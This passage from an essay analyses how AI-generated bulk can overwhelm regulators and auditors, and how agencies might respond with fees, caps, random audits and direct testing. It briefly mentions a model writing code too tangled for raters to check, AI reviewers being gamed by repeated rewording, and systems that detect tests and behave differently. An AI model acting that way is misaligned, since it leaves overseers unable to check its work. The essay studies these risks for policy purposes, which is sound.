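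A company that wants to delay a new rule is in a different position from a licence applicant, because confusion slows the agency and does the company little harm. The flood of comments that Wagner described is therefore closer to using audit burden as a weapon than a licence application is.

### Cheap compliance

AI can also make honest files easier to check. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, both expect AI agents to take over much of the work of complying with regulations. Agents could run safety tests, watch for incidents and write the required reports. If they are right, a regulator could ask every company for an index, a list of changes and a source for each claim without adding much to anyone's costs.

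A demonstration by the US Department of Energy suggests how audit burden might be used as a weapon. ExecutiveGov reports that the team used AI to turn a reactor's safety analysis into a 208-page draft of material for an NRC licence application, with a list of information still missing from the full application. A reviewer would welcome that list, but the same tool could produce thousands of pages of padding.

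The reviewer can therefore make the submitter do the work of clarifying a document, which weakens the claim that bulk always takes less work to create than to remove. But AI reduces the work of writing that a valve is safe by more than it reduces the work of finding out whether it is. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some work will stay expensive, such as safety testing that needs human judgment, and that no AI can shorten a waiting period set by law.

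### Can AI readers restore the balance?

AI that speeds up writing files can also speed up reading them. In Naito's model, an agency that starts with time to spare never falls behind if its capacity grows by at least the same percentage as its load. Human reviewers can't sustain that growth for long, but AI readers might.

The benefit of an AI reader depends on whether people can check what it reports. If it reports that page 212 gives a pipe's temperature as 400°C and page 1,630 places a fuel line beside that pipe, an engineer can confirm this in minutes, and a false alarm wastes little time. But if it reports no problems in 2,000 pages, nobody can confirm that without reading the file. An agency that approves files based on such reports is relying on another grader that companies can game, with the same weaknesses as other AI judges.

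Companies could game an AI reader without meaning to. Suppose it misses a particular flaw in one out of ten versions of a file. If its misses were independent, a company that tried ten versions would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that passed. Real versions of a file resemble each other, so the chance would be lower. Still, staff who keep rewording a passage until the AI reader stops flagging it may get rid of the warning without fixing the flaw.

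This is a problem for one of O'Keefe and Frazier's proposals. They suggest that regulators could presume that a company complies with the law if it properly uses an approved AI compliance tool, unless the regulator shows otherwise. A company that knowingly manipulated the tool would lose this protection, but one that reworded its file in good faith might not. O'Keefe and Frazier also want approved tools to be widely available, and their sample law caps the price of an evaluation at $10,000. That helps small firms, but it lets a large company make ten attempts for at most $100,000. A regulator could give companies one tool and keep a different one for its own checks. It could also plant known errors in some files to measure how many its own tool misses.

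Governments have cautiously started to use AI readers. They introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues found, usually for a single step such as analysing public comments. Dave and colleagues propose going much further in reactor licensing. AI agents for the applicant and the regulator would exchange questions and answers, while people would still make the important safety decisions. They project that this would cut a review from 42 months to 15 and its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. Their projections don't cover how many flaws reviewers would miss.

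The law may also limit AI readers. Former officials warn that courts could overturn government actions if agencies used AI to help make the rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for keeping generative AI out of nuclear permitting because even a tiny error could compromise safety. That is a good argument against letting AI write or approve a safety analysis unchecked, but a weaker one against using AI to find contradictions that an engineer then confirms.

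### Does approval wait for understanding?

Bulk is most useful to a submitter when running out of time leads to approval.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens if the reviewer runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| The audit is voluntary | The White House accord with AI companies | The company can release its model anyway |
| Approval by default | New chemicals in the US before 2016 | The company could start production after 90 days |
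| Refusal needs reasons | US patents | The examiner may grant a patent that more searching would have ruled out |
| Nothing happens without approval | New reactors in the US | The applicant waits |

US chemical regulation shows how much it matters what happens when a reviewer doesn't act in time. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency acted to stop it. Congress then required the EPA to reach a decision on each chemical's safety before production could begin. Reviews have often run late since then, and more of the burden of delay now falls on companies. An unclear file used to help a company by using up the 90 days, but now it is more likely to delay production.

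The best evidence that hurried reviewers approve more comes from patent examination. US examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted. A study cited by Naito found that they then searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners are more experienced, which should have improved their decisions, so the lack of time is a plausible explanation. However, the study measured the effect of less time per file, not the effect of longer files.

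Deadlines can weaken a strict rule. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to finish reviews of new reactors within 18 months. The NRC can still refuse an application it doesn't understand, but it can no longer keep asking questions indefinitely. Officials who expect criticism for a refusal may be tempted to approve.

Outside audits of AI companies are closer to the first row of the table. A company can release a model without its auditor's approval, but confusing the auditor could still help the company by keeping a bad finding out of the audit report.

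### Does the bulk hide anything?

Much of the overload comes from people who have no dangerous product to conceal. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) complain about a flood of survey papers, which summarise other papers. In about a month they saw more than five reviews of a single standard for connecting AI models to other software. When they compared ten recent surveys on one topic, any two shared about 60% to 70% of their references. Peer reviewers lose hours checking such surveys, but the people who write them mostly seem to want publications and citations.

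Padding in one company's file can also keep an agency from finding a flaw in another's. If the agency spends a month on the padding, it has a month less for competitors' files, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

A confusing file is weak evidence of concealment. Suppose 5% of companies are hiding a serious flaw and all of them submit confusing files, as do 40% of honest companies. Then 43% of all companies submit confusing files, and only 12% of those files come from a company hiding a serious flaw (0.05 / 0.43).

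The regulator learns more by asking for a clear version. Suppose nine in ten honest companies can supply one, but only half of those with something to hide do. Among companies that don't supply one, the share with something to hide then rises to 40%. That still isn't proof, but it would justify a full investigation. Investigators could compare the file with what the company told its own managers. It would be much stronger evidence if a plain internal warning had become 60 vague pages in the official version, or if the company had prepared a summary and then withheld it, as BAE Systems did with its count of the Nimrod's open hazards.

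### Has anyone done this deliberately?

No publicly documented case shows an AI system, or a company using one, deliberately making a file too hard to check to get something past a regulator, though some cases come close.

In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns, and its board rejected the plan 7 to 5. The regulator usually gets a handful of comments on an item, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three said they knew nothing about the messages.

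The campaign was deliberate, and the staff did not have time to check 20,000 senders. But it created an impression of public opposition rather than burying a flaw in a technical file. The AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the messages may have been genuine. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court, so the headline's claim that the comments swayed the decision is plausible but unproven.

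SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials elsewhere in the US have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, but it doesn't say whether AI wrote them. Schmitz and colleagues also found a few organised campaigns that sent masses of requests for government records or challenges to voters' registrations. These were deliberate attempts to use volume, but the senders were not companies seeking approval for a product. Some people in Brazil used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits, but this is ordinary forgery and doesn't depend on overloading anyone.

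In the closest case involving an AI system, from Wen and colleagues' study, a model wrote tangled code that raters gave up reading, but nothing suggests that the model meant to confuse anyone.

The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary approval and the motive might come out only through a leak or a lawsuit. The evidence so far shows that AI can increase the burden on reviewers and that some people exploit volume on purpose, but not that a company has combined the two to hide a dangerous product.

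### When the audit is the burden

Regulators can overload companies as well. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. That is 8% of annual revenue for a company that earns €5 million, but only 0.004% for one that earns €10 billion. Such rules can therefore keep small competitors out of the market.

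O'Keefe and Frazier collect evidence of regulatory burden in other fields. The average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, by one estimate. Environmental impact statements for US federal projects took an average of 1,675 days, according to a 2014 report. Another study found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store. Some of this regulation provides real protection, and some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. None of these figures measures how much safety work the paperwork displaced, but an engineer cannot test the product while filling in forms. If Frimpong's untested hypothesis about regulation is right, more audit demands could even leave a company with less control of its AI systems.

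A demand for records can also be used as a weapon. In October 2026, West Virginia's attorney general demanded ten years of internal records from several environmental groups, as part of an investigation into "alleged unfair or deceptive acts". West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *McCuskey Investigates Climate, Environmental Groups Over Alleged 'Deceptive' Acts* (2026) reports that at least two groups asked a judge to throw out the demands as harassment. The attorney general's office withdrew its demand to a third group, the Sierra Club, as the group prepared to sue. Whether or not the investigation is justified, a small organisation has to search its files or pay lawyers before anyone has proved it did anything wrong.

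O'Keefe and Frazier suggest passing some AI safety laws now but letting them take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would protect small firms, but they acknowledge that the dangerous capabilities could arrive before the cheap compliance tools. Regulators can also reduce the burden immediately, without losing any protection, by dropping each required item for which no answer would change their decision.

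### What regulators can do about overload

| Response | What it costs | Who may lose out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limits | Little | Applicants with complicated but honest cases | The text becomes denser or moves to appendices |
| Fees | Little, and they raise money | Small firms and poor applicants | Rich companies simply pay |
| A cap on submissions | Identity checks and longer waits | People with urgent needs | Each submission becomes longer |
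| Random deep audits | Many expert hours per file | The firms selected, which must answer more questions | Most files get only a light check |
| Refusing unclear files | Time to explain what is unclear | Firms without experienced staff or lawyers | Officials may use it to block firms they dislike |
| Testing the system itself | Experts, equipment and access | Small developers, if they have to pay | The system may behave differently in tests |

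Patent offices have long used fees and limits. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a sentence that defines what the patent protects) after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. According to research that Naito cites, after the office raised its charges for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their patents just as broad. Descriptions grew longer where offices charged for claims but not effectively for length. The US patent office tried to limit most applicants to 25 claims in 2007 but withdrew the rule two years later after a court challenge.

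A regulator that charges for its reviewers' time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, doesn't have to choose which feature of a file to count. The charge gives applicants a reason to submit files that are quick to review, though it also gives the agency less reason to hurry. A discount for small firms would make it fairer.

Naito prefers a cap on submissions that applicants cannot pay to exceed. Each person could make a few ordinary submissions freely. For each extra one, they would have to prove their identity and then spend their own time waiting. In simulations based on assumed figures, this and related limits kept the review load within capacity for a median of three years longer than strengthening review alone. The advantage mostly disappeared if applicants learned to get around the limits within about six years. A cap suits patent offices and courts better than AI regulation,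 where few companies submit files. It would make more sense to limit how often AI companies can revise a file during a review, except for urgent safety fixes.

Random full audits use scarce experts well. Suppose an agency receives 40 files a year and has 200 days to review them. It could spend five days on each, or it could pick eight at random for 20 days each and spend a day on each of the others. If a full audit finds 90% of serious flaws, a company hiding one has at least an 18% chance of getting caught. A penalty of about six times what the company stands to gain would then deter it. This works less well for disasters that no penalty can make up for, so the most dangerous systems need a full audit every time.

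When an agency refuses an unclear file, the work goes back to the company, which knows the system and can usually explain it with the least effort. The agency should publish its standard in advance, allow appeals, and offer small firms a template or an adviser. It also needs the power to make companies wait. Auditors under a voluntary scheme lack that power, but they can borrow a practice from financial auditing. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence issues a "disclaimer of opinion" instead of a pass. If the disclaimer is public, customers and investors learn that the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

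Testing the system itself makes padding less useful, because extra pages don't change how a model behaves in the test. But testing costs more than reading documents, and a product can be built to detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars were. Tests also reveal little about rare failures or how a company trained its model, so the regulator will still need some documents and someone with enough time to read them.
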